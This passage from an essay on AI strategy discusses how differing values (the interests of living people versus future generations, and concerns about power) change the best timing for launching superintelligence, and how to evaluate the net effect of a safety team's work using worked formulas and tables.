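Some of the disagreement really is about values. Nick Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that the far future matters enormously. But Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today count. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. If all goes well, medicine could keep everyone's death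 rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with probability x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever x is below about 97%.

Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that living people do best if developers launch once the risk has fallen to

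(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19%. At that point, waiting another year would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year.

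A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* changed one assumption and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. The table compares this case with Bostrom's and with that of someone who cares only whether humanity survives. In every row, the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

| What the decision-maker values | Best delay | Risk at launch |
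|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of people alive today | 8 months | 19% |
| The same, but would give up a tenth of it for later generations | 11 years | 6% |
| Only the survival of humanity | 29 years | 1% |

The last row assumes that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. It follows a rule from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which is to wait until another year's safety progress would raise the chance of survival by no more than those other dangers would lower it. The facts about AI are the same in all three rows, so the gap between eight months and 29 years comes entirely from values.

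Values can also change the verdict on a safety team. Binder warned that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction. Bostrom's formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the risk starts at 40%, research reduces it by a tenth each year, and developers launch when it reaches 19%, after about seven years. If a safety team halves the risk on the first day, the developers launch after eight months, still at 19%. People alive today get the benefits six and a half years sooner, but later generations are hardly any safer. A lasting improvement in safety research would do more for later generations, because if research reduced the risk by a fifth each year, the same developers would wait until it was about 10%.

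In replies on the LessWrong page for *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that only living people matter, but thought that view could be one part of a more plausible one. He also writes that the analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. Others may use it less carefully. In his newsletter *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) headed his summary of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

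Habryka objected in the replies that living people do care about the future of humanity, so a calculation that ignores it misrepresents their interests. Jan Kulveit made a similar point about parents who want their children to have happy lives. Another participant doubted that this concern is strong, citing falling birth rates and the weak response to climate change. What people want is partly a factual question, so if policy should follow their wishes, better evidence of those wishes could settle some of this disagreement too.

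Bostrom's practical advice also depends on a prediction. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause before deploying it fully. Someone who put later generations first could accept that prediction and still want a much longer pause.

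People with the same values may also have different interests. If the starting risk is 20%, the same formula implies that someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait about four years, while someone with ten years left should want to launch at once. The person with ten years left would gain from an immediate launch at any risk up to 48%.

### Who should hold power

Some people who judge by who leads care about who would hold power after a safe transition, as well as about the risk of extinction. Suppose one company has a 10% chance of causing extinction but would rule the world forever if it succeeded, while another has a 12% chance but would share power. Anyone who cares only about survival should prefer the first company, even though it would rule forever.

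Bostrom leaves this question out of his paper, and his readers disagreed about it. One expected the powerful to align AI to themselves and dominate everyone else permanently, which he considered worse than extinction if it meant inescapable servitude. Another thought eternal life under a vain but generous dictator would be far better than today's world, with its death and suffering. They disagreed partly about how cruel rulers would be, but people who expected a generous dictator could still disagree about whether to accept him.

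Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require everyone's consent, because that would amount to a ban. He also suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. His demand for consent stands even if he is wrong about that, because a risk being worth taking for other people doesn't necessarily give you the right to take it for them.

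### What the three criteria leave out

None of the three criteria measures how much a team's research improved safety. Suppose that two teams each bring AI two weeks closer, with the same effect on takeoff and on the order of the companies. With the 4% yearly chance of AGI used earlier, the lost time lowers the chance of survival by 0.15 percentage points. One team finds a method that reduces the risk by 0.6 points, or 0.3 points for each week of speed-up, and the other finds nothing useful. The two teams still score the same on all three criteria.

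This ratio is worth estimating but easy to get wrong. Soares would object that a large gain in the wrong kind of research can't replace time for work that has to be done in sequence. Developers may also respond to a safer system by launching sooner, as in the example above. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that some safety knowledge comes from ordinary progress in AI, so people who hold back capabilities research may know less when they reach the dangerous level. The team should get credit only for what researchers would not have learned anyway.

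The criteria also omit the chance that governments will halt AI development. If a halt would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points, a safety team that makes a halt one percentage point more likely raises the chance of survival by 0.2 points, which outweighs the two lost weeks. A team that reassures governments too much could do as much harm by making a halt less likely.

It isn't obvious how a speed-up affects that chance. Another reader of the LessWrong post expected governments to be very sceptical of transforming society within a decade, and thought unusually rapid change would provoke an unusually strong backlash. When someone pointed out that OpenAI had successfully lobbied against strict European rules, he replied that the dispute had only been about whether systems such as GPT-3 were high-risk, and that he expected governments to win when the stakes were higher.

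Bostrom lists ways a campaign for a pause could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse one later. If nobody listens and no disaster follows, those who gave the warning lose credibility. AI companies may also unite against the campaign and push safety researchers aside. One of his readers answered that a pause in 2023 might have come too early, but that one in 2026 probably would not. That seems right, since AI development has probably entered its late stage.

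### Choosing a criterion afterwards

The participant from the practical camp was asked what good Amodei and his colleagues had done by worrying about risk while they scaled up GPT. He conceded that the release of GPT-3 had clearly sped AI up with no direct benefit for safety. He still defended it, arguing that without OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, none of the leading companies would care about the risk, and that a later start on better chips would have led to faster progress. He admitted that his opponent could credibly accuse him of "shifting the goalposts".

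He had moved from direct safety benefits to who leads and takeoff speed. The change was reasonable in his case because it followed from his view that researchers need to work on real systems. But someone without such a view could switch criteria whenever an argument was going badly. Suppose each of the three criteria is equally likely to count a piece of work as good or bad, independently of the others. A defender who can choose the criterion afterwards can then defend seven pieces of work out of eight, and a critic who can do the same can condemn just as many. Real effects are not independent, so the true shares are probably lower, but the freedom to choose still makes a favourable verdict weak evidence.

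People can change their verdict on AI research over time without changing the criterion they judge it by. Astral Codex Ten describes OpenAI as thinking in 2023 that its research was good at the time but might be bad later, which is what judging by takeoff speed implies. To make such a claim testable, a company should say in advance what evidence would show that it was time to slow down. It should then slow down if that evidence appears, even if a rival is close behind.

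### What an estimate should state

A fair estimate first states its unit and which system's arrival it dates. Takeoff speed needs to be defined even more carefully. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen considers fast and slow takeoff bad concepts because they are unclear, and he calls Christiano's definition in terms of world output arbitrary. An estimate can avoid the terms "fast" and "slow" by giving the number of months between two named levels of AI.

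The estimate also requires specifying which teams are missing in the counterfactual and what their members do instead. If the argument involves an overhang, the estimate should include when somebody else would have used it up. A reader of Conjecture's post imagined a world in which an overhang was the only thing between people and AGI, where using it up faster would plainly be bad.

The estimate should then give the effects on all three criteria, even if its author thinks only one of them matters. To combine them, though, it should count early time and late time separately, because a change in the arrival date already includes any change in late time. Here is how a full estimate might look for the invented team from the first section, with invented weights and two further effects:

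| Effect | Weight | Change in the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months less early time | 0.1 points a month | −0.5 points |
| 2 months more late time | 0.3 points a month | +0.6 points |
| 1 month less lead | 0.2 points a month | −0.2 points |
| New safety methods | Estimated directly | +0.3 points |
| A halt becomes 2 points less likely | 0.2 points for each point | −0.4 points |
| Total | | −0.2 points |

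With these weights, the team did slight harm. If a late month is worth five early ones instead of three, the total becomes +0.2 points. Leaving out the effect on a halt changes the total by the same amount. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion can therefore point to the row they would change. If they accept every row and still object, they probably care about something other than survival, such as who will hold power or how many people alive today will live to see the benefits.
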